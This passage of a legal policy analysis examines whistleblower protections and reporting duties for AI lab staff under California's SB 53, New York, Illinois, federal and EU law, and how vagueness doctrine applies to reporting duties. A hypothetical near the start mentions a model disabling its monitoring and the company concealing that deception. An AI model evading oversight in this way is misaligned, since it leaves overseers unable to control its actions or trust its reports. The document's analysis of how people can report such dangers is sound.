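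SB 53 made section 1102.5 much more useful to AI lab staff, because it created new laws for their employers to break. LawAI lists several violations that any employee, covered or not, can now report:

- The company makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.
- It does not report a critical safety incident on time.
- It does not follow its own published safety framework.
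- It releases a model without the required transparency report.

These reports may go to the Office of Emergency Services, since it is a government agency. The engineer who noticed a model disabling its monitoring could report there if she had reasonable cause to believe the company had missed its deadline for reporting the deception. But she would have to wait until the deadline passed, whereas a covered employee could report the danger on the day they found it.

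The tester could report the misleading summary. The summary may be legal if her finding does not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, but she might have a better case under the company's safety framework. If the framework promised to disclose every serious test result, breaking that promise would violate state law. A company that wants to avoid such complaints therefore has a reason to promise less in its framework.

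### New York and Illinois

The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois protect reports of danger as well as lawbreaking, and neither requires the danger to be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as an exception to the usual state approach, but Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025.

| Law | Persons | Trigger | Belief standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | A violation of federal, state or local law | Reasonable cause to believe |
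| California, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Covered employees of frontier developers | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief |
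| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees, including many people whom a company calls contractors | A violation of state or federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Good faith belief |

According to LawAI, New York's law covers a significant harm to even one person. A tester there would not have to estimate deaths or show that the model had acted without human oversight. An employee must make a good faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, but there are exceptions, including when the danger is imminent and serious or when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. The tester could rely on the second exception.

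Illinois sets a more lenient standard than California for what the employee must believe. An employee in Illinois who honestly misreads a test result is still protected, a protection the junior tester in California lacks. The company could still dismiss her for incompetence, but it would have to show that this was the real reason.

Which of these laws protects an employee usually depends on where she works. A researcher in San Francisco will normally rely on California law even if her company has an office in New York, so two employees in different states who report the same danger in the same model may have different rights.

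### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress could remove these differences. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry, not only at frontier developers.

The bill has two triggers. One is an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The definition contains no threshold for harm, so an engineer who found a weak password on the server holding a model's weights could report it at once, even if nobody had tried to get in.

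Under the bill, an "AI violation" can be a breach of federal law connected with AI. A breach of SB 53, a state law, would not count. But the term also includes "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, which is the part of the bill that could help the tester most.

Under the bill, an employee who discloses a substantial and specific danger is protected only if the employer has failed to respond appropriately, or the employee reasonably believes that it has. This is slightly narrower than the bill's supporters suggest. Sayidali and colleagues describe it simply as protecting employees who disclose such a danger. The tester's managers released the model and left out her result, so she could easily argue that they failed to respond. A colleague who discovered a danger in the morning and called the government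 that afternoon would be in a weaker position, because the company would have had no time to act. Congress could close this gap by making the danger alone enough for protection.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that staff shortages were putting the public at risk, though she eventually won it back. In 2010, a federal appeals court held in her case that the relevant factors were how likely the harm was, when it might occur, and what its consequences would be. These factors are flexible and do not require mass casualties, but likelihood and timing are what AI researchers disagree about most.

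The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a person who "reasonably believes" there is a vulnerability or violation, although Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill as requiring only good faith. Courts that apply the same words in other federal whistleblower laws generally require a belief that is both honest and reasonable, so the bill would give the mistaken junior tester no more protection than SB 53 does.

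Under the bill, an AI lab employee could report to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. If her employer retaliated, she would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal court and a jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. She could win reinstatement, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Legal 500 notes that the bill, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, offers no reward for reporting.

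The bill's remedies may not cover equity, which matters most to some lab employees. A researcher on a salary of $400,000 who spent a year out of work could recover $800,000 in double back pay, but her equity might be worth several million. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether a court would treat cancelling equity as retaliation under the bill, or would dismiss its value as speculative because the company is private. They recommend adding a sentence to settle this. They also criticise the bill for omitting unpaid testers and academics. It defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, so a volunteer who lost access to a model after reporting a flaw would have no claim.

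The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has made little progress, despite sponsors in both parties and a letter of support from 22 groups (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). This is partly because the Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he cannot schedule a committee vote on it himself.

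Grassley has tried two ways around this. In June 2026, he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They praised the amendment for including contractors, although the original bill already covers them. In late September, Grassley sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November, so the attempt did not succeed.

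Members of Congress were still pressing for additions to the defence bill on 1 December, when Lau and colleagues reviewed the month's events. S. 1792, like the incident-reporting bills, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### European protection

The EU's general whistleblowing law, Directive 2019/1937, requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Before that date, the Directive protected a worker at an AI company only if her report concerned another field it covers, such as product safety or data protection.

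The Directive protects far more people than the American laws do. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, unpaid trainees, job applicants and people who work for a supplier. It also protects the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers this important for the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI, but California's SB 53 has no such rule.

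To be protected, a worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. She may report within the company or go directly to the authorities. She may also go to the press if an earlier report to the authorities has produced no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If she reported anonymously and her employer later identifies her, she keeps her protection. In court, she has to show that she made a report and suffered harm, and the employer must then prove that the harm had another cause.

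Like section 1102.5, the Directive depends on a breach of law, but the AI Act imposes much broader duties on companies. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to, for example, public health, safety and security. If the tester's company released a model with no defence against an obvious method of bypassing its safeguards, she could reasonably argue that it had failed to mitigate such a risk. She would not have to show concealment or that more than 50 people might die. A broad duty on the company can therefore make up for the lack of a separate trigger for reports of danger.

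Workers can report suspected breaches by developers of general-purpose models directly to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. In November 2025 the Office opened an online channel where people can anonymously submit evidence, receive updates and answer follow-up questions in any official EU language. The Directive also requires authorities to keep a reporter's identity confidential. According to LawAI, California does not require anonymity or confidentiality for its external channels.

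A tester in San Francisco could also use the channel of the AI Office, which has the clearest powers over her employer, but she probably would not be protected if her employer found out. The Directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, and her job is in California. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient of reports, and a breach of the AI Act is not a violation of federal, state or local law under section 1102.5.

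Because Britain has left the EU, Google DeepMind's staff in London rely on a British law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. As in New York, a risk to one person is enough, but a worker who reports outside the company must usually go to an official body on a government list or meet stricter conditions.

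### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

A tester who is protected from dismissal may still worry that her employer will sue her for revealing confidential information. The sponsors of S. 1792 gave this as a main reason for the bill. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI employees from disclosing information to the federal government.

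The bill would prevent any contract from waiving the rights the bill creates. Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps only employees who have already spoken, not those kept silent by a sweeping agreement. They point to the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, under which a company breaks the law by imposing a silencing agreement, even if the agreement never silences anyone. The Commission brought a record number of cases under this rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

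SB 53 already takes a similar approach for covered employees. A frontier developer may not make, adopt, or enforce a policy or contract that prevents them from making a protected report. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents them from reporting lawbreaking under section 1102.5. California's law is stronger than the federal bill on this point, although the state has no enforcement record comparable to the Commission's.

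Trade secret law applies even to people who never signed a confidentiality agreement, and the results of tests on an unreleased model could easily be trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees and contractors immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law when they confidentially report suspected lawbreaking. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee.

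The immunity covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, but it may not cover a report of danger alone. If the tester tells the Attorney General that her company has published a misleading summary, she is reporting a suspected violation of SB 53. If she reports only that the model is catastrophically dangerous, SB 53 bars her employer from retaliating, but she may not be reporting a violation of any law. She could argue that a lawsuit against her would be retaliation. But a state legislature cannot change federal trade secret law, so a cautious lawyer would advise her to base her report on the summary if she honestly could.

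S. 1792 might not solve this problem because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. An employer could argue that revealing a trade secret without immunity was unlawful. Congress could rule out this argument by extending the immunity to any disclosure the bill protects. The EU Directive already has such a rule. A person who meets its conditions for a protected report does not break trade secret law by including a trade secret.

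The immunity does not excuse breaking into files that an employee has no permission to see, and it does not necessarily stop an employer from suing over how the employee collected evidence. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents and a laptop. He replied that he had given the documents to his lawyer to report illegal conduct. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether he qualified for immunity. A tester who copied thousands of files to support a report about one result would face a similar risk.

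### The argument over narrow scope

California's SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have extended its whistleblower protections to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

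There is a reasonable case for some limits. LawAI, despite its criticisms, accepts that staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents are likely to be best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. Having fewer people make and receive reports also reduces the chance that details of a dangerous capability will spread. Section 1102.5 still protects employees outside the group if they report a breach of SB 53.

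These points justify limiting where sensitive information may go more than limiting who may report it. A security engineer or contractor who finds a serious danger can describe it to the Attorney General as discreetly as a safety researcher can. If the report is mistaken, an official loses some time reviewing it. Agencies could receive too many poor reports, but New York and Illinois accept that risk across their whole economies, and comparatively few people work at frontier AI companies.

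SB 53 gives AI lab staff real but incomplete protection. Any employee of a frontier developer in California is now protected when reporting a false statement about catastrophic risk or a missed incident report, and a covered employee is also protected when reporting some dangers that break no law. The law is weakest for people who only arguably fit its definitions, because they cannot know in advance whether it protects them. If California used the same definitions for a duty to report, a security engineer who stayed silent could be penalized without having known that the duty applied to her.

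## When a law is too vague to enforce

The security engineer could argue that the state may not punish her under a law she had no way to understand. This is the legality principle, which both American and European courts apply. But courts accept a good deal of vagueness, so her chances would depend on the wording of the duty, the penalty, and the state of mind the offence required.

### Why laws should be clear

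In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells the story of King Rex, who tries to make laws for his subjects and fails in eight different ways. One of his codes is so obscure that neither citizens nor trained lawyers can understand it. Fuller concludes that laws should be general, public, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey. They should not apply to past conduct, and officials should enforce them as written. If a ruler ignores these requirements, people have no rules to follow, and it makes little sense to blame them for disobeying.

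Fuller thought that a familiar standard such as good faith could be clearer than an elaborate definition, and that false precision could do more harm than honest vagueness. SB 53's casualty threshold is an example of false precision, because it is exact but a tester can rarely apply it to a new model.

Some vagueness is unavoidable. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the unclear ones the penumbra. "Serious danger to the public" also has a core, which surely includes a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. A model that finds software flaws slightly faster than existing tools is in the penumbra. The phrase is a problem because so many real test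 results may fall there too.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished laws by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the legislature decides in advance what drivers must do. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable. Rules take more work to write, but standards are harder to follow because each driver must predict what a court would decide. Kaplow therefore favoured rules for common situations and standards for rare and varied ones.

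Dangerous incidents at AI labs are varied and still fairly rare, which favours a broad standard rather than a detailed rule. Courts would gradually clarify the standard case by case, but the first employee the state punished would bear much of the burden of finding out what it meant. The law on vagueness limits how much of that burden a state can impose on her.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

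The U.S. Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have long held that a vague law can violate this guarantee. In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished state contractors for paying workers less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Workers in the same place earned different amounts, and nobody could say where a locality ended. The Court's rule applies to any criminal law that "either forbids or requires" something in terms so vague that ordinary people must guess at its meaning, so it covers duties to report as well as prohibitions.

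The Court gave two reasons for this doctrine in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). People need fair warning of what the law demands so that they can obey it. A vague law also leaves basic policy decisions to police officers, judges and juries, who may apply it arbitrarily. The Court upheld Rockford's ban on noise that disturbs a school in session because the school setting made the ban's meaning clear enough.

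Courts can strike down a law solely because it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by police on the street to show "credible and reliable" identification, because it let each officer decide what was credible. A duty to report serious dangers could invite similar abuse. If dozens of employees had seen worrying results before an accident, an official could fine only the one who had embarrassed the government.

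Neither reason requires perfect clarity. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that doubtful marginal cases do not make a law void if it plainly covers the general class of offences it is aimed at. A law may also require people to make estimates. In *United States v. Petrillo* (1947), the Court held that Congress could make it a crime to force a radio station to hire more employees than it "needed", although people can disagree about how many a station needs.

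### When courts tolerate more vagueness

How clear a law must be depends on what kind of law it is. The leading case is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982). Flipside, a shop in the Illinois village, sold pipes, rolling papers and clips for holding marijuana cigarettes. The village required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside sued, though it could have asked the village for a ruling on what this covered. The Court upheld the law and listed the features that make the vagueness test stricter or more lenient.

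The hypothetical rule from the first section shows how these might apply to an AI lab. That rule applies when a tester has "reasonable cause to believe" that her employer has concealed a serious danger.

| Feature of the law | Effect on the test | The tester's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rather than criminal penalty | More lenient, because mistakes have less severe consequences | A fine, with no prison term |
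| Regulation of business | More lenient, because businesses can be expected to check the law before they act | Binds an individual, though in a specialised industry |
| A way to find out what the law means | More lenient | None, unless the safety office gives advice |
| A scienter requirement (guilty knowledge or intent) | More lenient | None: she can be in breach without believing there was any danger |
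| A threat to rights such as free speech | Stricter | Compels her to speak |

These features can support different conclusions, and the Court did not explain how to weigh them. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticises *Hoffman Estates* for relying on "blunt categorizations". Even the distinction between civil and criminal penalties is less helpful than it looks. Flipside could be fined at most $500 for each day of a violation, but the village admitted that its law was "quasi-criminal", and the Court accepted that a relatively strict test might be appropriate. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that civil penalties can be harsher than criminal ones and that people facing them deserve the same fair notice. A safety researcher might fear damage to her career more than the fine.

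The legislature could help the tester most by requiring proof of a culpable state of mind (scienter). Such a requirement mattered in *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952). Federal regulations required drivers carrying explosives or other dangerous liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A truck carrying one such chemical exploded in the Holland Tunnel in New York, injuring about 60 people. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of the trucking company, partly because the government would have to prove that the company knew of a safer practicable route or had deliberately failed to look for one.

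A scienter requirement can also make a phrase like the one in the tester's duty definite enough to enforce. The Espionage Act punishes certain people who obtain defence information with intent or "reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Court found the offence definite enough because the government had to prove scienter and bad faith. The tester's duty uses a similar phrase but does not require proof of either.

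A scienter requirement does not make "serious danger" more precise, but it protects the employee a vague duty is most unfair to, one who honestly misjudged a test result.

### Judging real and imaginary risks

A duty to report dangers requires people to judge risks, but the word "risk" may itself be too vague. The Supreme Court came close to settling this in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law imposed at least 15 years in prison on anyone who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies. The law counted as a violent felony any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

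Judges had to picture the "ordinary case" of each of the defendant's earlier crimes and decide how risky that was. They could not consider what he had actually done. Samuel Johnson had been convicted of possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, so the judges had to imagine whether the ordinary owner of an illegal shotgun might, for example, leave it in a cupboard or take it to a robbery.

The Court struck down the clause because it combined two uncertainties. Judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk of an imaginary crime, and they did not know how much risk was enough. The justices had already interpreted the clause in four cases, and lower courts still disagreed about which questions to ask. But the Court said it did not generally doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. It quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote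 a century earlier that a person's fate often depends on estimating some matter of degree correctly.

The tester's duty falls between these two situations. Her evidence is that a particular model completed particular tasks, but the danger depends on future events, such as who uses the model and how well their targets can defend themselves. A court would probably treat this as a judgement about real facts, since juries make similar predictions when they decide whether a factory owner created a substantial risk. The duty would be easier to challenge if it required her to report any dangerous *type* of model, because she would then have to imagine a typical model and a typical user.

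Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Johnson* applies. SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA's residual clause as vague* (2015) notes that Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, accused the majority of "transforming vagueness doctrine". It also discusses whether the real problem was the method of imagining ordinary cases. If so, the decision offers little help to an employee whose duty depends on a test she ran herself.

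### A duty that depended on expert judgement

The closest precedent for the tester's duty comes from abortion law. In 1974, Pennsylvania passed a law that required doctors performing abortions to try to save the foetus if they determined that it "is viable", or if there was "sufficient reason to believe that the fetus may be viable". A viable foetus could survive outside the womb, with artificial help if necessary. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Court struck down this requirement by six votes to three.

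The Court could not tell whether "sufficient reason" meant sufficient in the view of the doctor who was there or of a panel of experts looking back. It was also unclear whether "may be viable" covered a stage of pregnancy before viability. Doctors had to estimate a foetus's chances of survival from imprecise evidence, such as its approximate age and weight. Even those who agreed on the chances disagreed about how high they had to be for the foetus to count as viable. Much the same uncertainties later led the Court to strike down the clause in *Johnson*.

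A doctor could also be convicted for an honest mistake, which made the law worse. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that without a requirement of scienter (knowledge of wrongdoing), the law was little more than "a trap for those who act in good faith". Another part of the law also failed because it did not make clear whether a doctor could put the woman's health ahead of the foetus's survival. The Court demanded greater precision when a law threatens criminal penalties and imposes conflicting duties of such importance.

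An AI tester could make a similar argument. She would have to estimate what a model could do from a test whose reliability experts dispute, and then decide how much danger is "serious". If a court later preferred a different expert's opinion, she could be fined for an honest mistake. Her duty to report may also conflict with a contract that requires her to keep the result secret. But if the statute overrode the contract and protected every good faith report, a tester who was unsure could safely report, an option the Pennsylvania doctors lacked.

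"Reasonable cause to believe" also has a more settled meaning than "sufficient reason to believe", and a civil fine is less serious than a criminal conviction. The Pennsylvania law threatened the right to abortion, which was a constitutional right until the Court's 2022 ruling in *Dobbs*. Decisions since *Colautti* describe it as overruled in part on other grounds, and one law review article lists it among the cases abrogated by *Dobbs*. The Court's reasoning about vagueness does not depend on the right to abortion, but a judge who wanted to uphold a reporting duty could give the decision less weight.

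The Court did not decide in *Colautti* whether a better-drafted law would need scienter. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), it protected doctors' judgement by interpreting a statute to require proof that a doctor accused of unlawfully prescribing opioids knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorised. A court could interpret an AI reporting duty in the same way if the wording allowed it, but the legislature would do better to write the requirement into the law.

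### Punishing someone for doing nothing

A person can break a duty to report simply by doing nothing, and she may not realise that the law requires her to act. Even a perfectly clear statute does not solve that problem.

In the 1950s, Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Virginia Lambert, who had been convicted of forgery, had lived there for over seven years. When the police arrested her on suspicion of another offence, they found that she had never registered. A court refused to let her prove that she had not known about the requirement, fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

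In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the justices reversed Lambert's conviction for failing to register by five votes to four. They accepted that ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, but her conduct had been "wholly passive", and nothing about living in a city would prompt someone to ask whether she had to register. The state therefore had to prove that Lambert knew of the duty, or probably knew, and still failed to comply.

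This decision would help a security engineer whose company had never told her that a new reporting duty applied to her, but it would help her much less if she had signed a notice explaining the duty. The Court also distinguished Lambert's situation from the regulation of business activities, and from a failure to act in circumstances that should alert a person to the consequences. Watching a model plan a cyberattack might well be such a circumstance.

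*Lambert* protects people who do not know about the duty. A tester who had read the statute but thought her model was safe could not rely on *Lambert*. She would have to argue that the trigger was vague or that the offence required scienter.

Justice Felix Frankfurter predicted in dissent that *Lambert* would become "a derelict on the waters of the law", because so many statutes punish people for failing to do things they did not know they had to do. He was largely right, and the Court observed in *Texaco v. Short* (1982) that the decision's application had been limited. Legislators can easily avoid this notice problem by requiring employers to tell every affected employee about the duty to report, and making that notice a condition of any penalty.

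### European standards of legality

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing anyone for something that was not a criminal offence at the time. The European Court of Human Rights also interprets it as requiring the law to define offences clearly. The court looks at the nature and severity of a penalty as well as its label, so a state cannot avoid Article 7 by calling a punitive fine "administrative".

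The standard of clarity comes from *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), a free speech case. English courts had banned a planned *Sunday Times* article on thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as a contempt of court. The European Court of Human Rights held that a law must be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with advice if necessary. It accepted that many laws are inevitably vague and that complete certainty is impossible. The court found that the contempt rules met this standard, but the newspaper won on other grounds.

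In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that professionals can be expected to take special care in judging the risks of their work. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptic sprays, and a French court convicted him of illegally selling medicines. He argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too unclear, and French courts had disagreed about some products. The European Court rejected his claim because a lawyer would have warned him that he might be prosecuted.

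After *Cantoni*, an AI company could hardly complain that a reporting duty is vague, because it can afford lawyers and has time to consult them. The decision is harder to apply to the tester. She is a professional, but she may have only 72 hours to act, and her employer's lawyers don't represent her. A state that expects her to take legal advice should make independent advice available. Otherwise, her ability to foresee the consequences may depend on whether she can pay for a lawyer at short notice.

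Germany has a stricter rule in Article 103(2) of its constitution, the Basic Law. An act may be punished, including by a regulatory fine, only if a law defined it as punishable before it took place. The legislature must decide the main conditions of punishment itself, and the courts must interpret any remaining vague terms as precisely as they can.

In 2010, the Federal Constitutional Court applied this to the crime of breach of trust, which punishes people who harm property interests they have a duty to protect. The court upheld the offence despite its very broad wording, but overturned the convictions of several bank directors who had approved risky loans. The criminal courts had not properly established how much financial damage the risk had caused, and they could not treat a vague possibility of loss as a loss. By analogy, a German court might uphold a duty to report serious AI dangers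 but insist on specific evidence of how dangerous a model was before punishing an employee for staying silent.

### What "unenforceable" can mean

People who call a duty to report unenforceable may have any of four outcomes in mind.

- A court strikes the law down, as in *Colautti*, and the state cannot use it against anyone. Such claims often fail, even in areas as contested as abortion. In the *Welty Summary Judgment Opinion* (2025), for example, a federal court ruled that Tennessee's ban on "abortion trafficking" was not void for vagueness.
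- A court narrows the law by interpretation and keeps the rest. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague fraud offence to bribes and kickbacks, which were its clear core.
- The law remains valid, but the state cannot apply it to a particular defendant. Los Angeles could not punish Lambert, for instance, but it could still punish people who knew that they had to register.
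- The law is valid, but nobody enforces it. Prosecutors may find violations too hard to prove, or may not want to punish an employee when the company caused the danger.

A lawyer challenging the tester's duty would have to choose between a facial challenge, which attacks the whole law, usually before anyone has been punished, and an as-applied challenge, which concerns one person's conduct. *Hoffman Estates* made facial challenges difficult. Unless a law threatens constitutionally protected conduct, the challenger must show that it is vague in all its applications, and a person who has clearly broken it cannot complain that it might be unclear for others. The tester would therefore probably lose if she had hidden a report that a model had already killed someone.

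*Johnson* made this less certain. The Court wrote that a vague law is not valid just because it clearly covers some conduct. It noted that it had once struck down a ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for groceries, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously be unreasonable. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and an American court could follow either approach when considering a duty to report.

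Courts are often more likely to narrow a vague law than to strike it down. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised in *Winters v. New York* (1948) that a state court's interpretation can cure a vague statute. Federal judges must also consider any limits that a state agency has placed on a law. An AI safety office could therefore help save its own statute by publishing examples of what employees must report. British and European judges have less power to strike laws down. British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it.

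### Why vague protections fail differently

A vague whistleblower protection is much less likely to be void than a vague duty to report. The protection penalises employers, which can take legal advice. An employer that is unsure which reports the law protects can avoid any risk by not retaliating for any of them. It is also liable only if it acted because of the report, so it usually knows that it is punishing someone for reporting.

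The employee is in a worse position, because a court may uphold the law and still decide, after she has lost her job, that her report did not qualify. The Court said in *Hoffman Estates* that people "steer far wider" of an unlawful zone when its boundaries are unclear. An employee who is unsure whether the law protects her does this by telling nobody.

Doctors face a similar problem when an abortion ban has a vague exception. Bartlett (2023) writes in *Physician Mens Rea* that the imprecise judgement such an exception requires leaves providers considerably worried about being prosecuted for using their medical discretion. The analogy is imperfect, because doctors risk prison while a whistleblower usually risks her career, but both have to act before they know whether the law will protect them.

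Unlike a vague protection for employees who report, a vague duty to report pushes cautious employees to report every odd test result, so legislators should think further before copying a protection's trigger into a duty.

### Testing the argument step by step

The case that a vague trigger makes a duty to report unenforceable depends on five premises, which have very different degrees of support.

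1. *Experts disagree about which AI systems are seriously dangerous.* This is a claim about AI rather than law, and it is true of many test results. It is less true of events. Whether someone stole a model's weights, for example, does not depend on a theory of AI risk.

2. *The state may not punish people under a law that fails to give fair notice.* American and European courts both accept this. *Connally* and *Lambert* show that it also covers laws that require people to act.

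3. *A law fails to give fair notice whenever experts disagree about how to apply it.* Courts reject this as a general rule. *Harriss* allows doubtful cases at the margins, *Petrillo* allows estimates, and Cantoni lost although French judges had disagreed about some of the products. *Colautti* supports a narrower claim, that a law may be void if it leaves both the size of a risk and the threshold unclear and then punishes honest mistakes.

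4. *Nothing else in the law makes up for the vague trigger.* This depends on the drafting. Scienter helps most, but advice from a regulator, published examples and a civil penalty would also count in the law's favour. The fact that the duty compels speech would count against it.

5. *If the trigger is too vague, the whole duty is unenforceable.* This follows only if a court strikes down the duty. A court might instead limit it to clear cases or excuse one employee, and the state could go on enforcing it against others.

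The vagueness argument is fairly strong against the invented rule, which leaves "serious danger" undefined and can punish a tester who honestly saw no danger. It is much weaker against a duty that applies only to employees who know of a serious danger and deliberately stay silent. Limiting the duty this way might keep courts from striking it down, but prosecutors would have to prove what an employee knew, so they might almost never use it.

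## How other fields word individual reporting duties, and how courts have treated them

Laws in other fields impose reporting duties about as broad as the tester's invented one, and courts have mostly upheld them. The four laws in this table differ in how much they leave to the judgement of the person who must report.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty for an individual |
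|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child Abuse and Neglect Reporting Act (California) | Teachers, doctors, social workers and others in more than 40 listed occupations | Knowing or reasonably suspecting that a child is a victim of abuse or neglect | At once by telephone, then in writing within 36 hours | Six months in jail and $1,000; a year and $5,000 if the silence was wilful and the child died or suffered great bodily injury |
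| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) (United States) | Chemical companies and, according to the regulator, employees able to appreciate the information | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical "presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment" | 30 days; 24 hours for emergency contamination | About $50,000 a day; a year in prison if the violation was knowing or wilful, or 15 years if it was both and the person knew that it put somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
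| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) (United States) | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers; the Act also punishes individuals for wilful violations | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, after an investigation of up to ten working days | Five years in prison |
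| Regulation 376/2014 (EU) | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other listed staff | An event on an official list that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety | 72 hours | Each country sets its own |

### Suspecting child abuse

California's present law replaced one that depended on what the reporter personally thought. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), a hospital doctor treated an eleven-month-old girl for a twisting fracture of her leg and sent her home, where she was injured again. The statute at that time required a report if it appeared to the doctor that somebody had deliberately hurt the child. The California Supreme Court held that the girl's lawyers could prove a breach only by showing that he had actually reached that opinion. A doctor who carelessly failed to think of abuse might have committed malpractice but had not broken the reporting law.

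In 1980 the legislature adopted an objective standard. A suspicion is now reasonable if the facts could lead a person in a similar position, drawing on their training and experience where appropriate, to suspect abuse. The reporter doesn't need to be certain or to have found any specific medical sign of abuse.

The duty is personal, so a teacher who tells only her head teacher has not fulfilled it, and no supervisor may stop her from reporting. Before she starts work, her employer must have her sign a statement that she knows about the duty and will comply. She could therefore hardly use the defence that succeeded for Virginia Lambert, who did not know that she had to register with the police. If the teacher's report turns out to be wrong, she is immune from civil and criminal liability for it.

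Several people prosecuted under similar laws in other states have argued that the trigger is too vague. In *People v. Cavaiani* (1988), Michigan charged a family therapist with failing to report suspected sexual abuse of a girl by her father. The therapist challenged the phrase "reasonable cause to suspect" as too vague, but the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected his argument. It added that a therapist with grounds for suspicion could not block a state investigation by deciding for himself that no abuse had happened.

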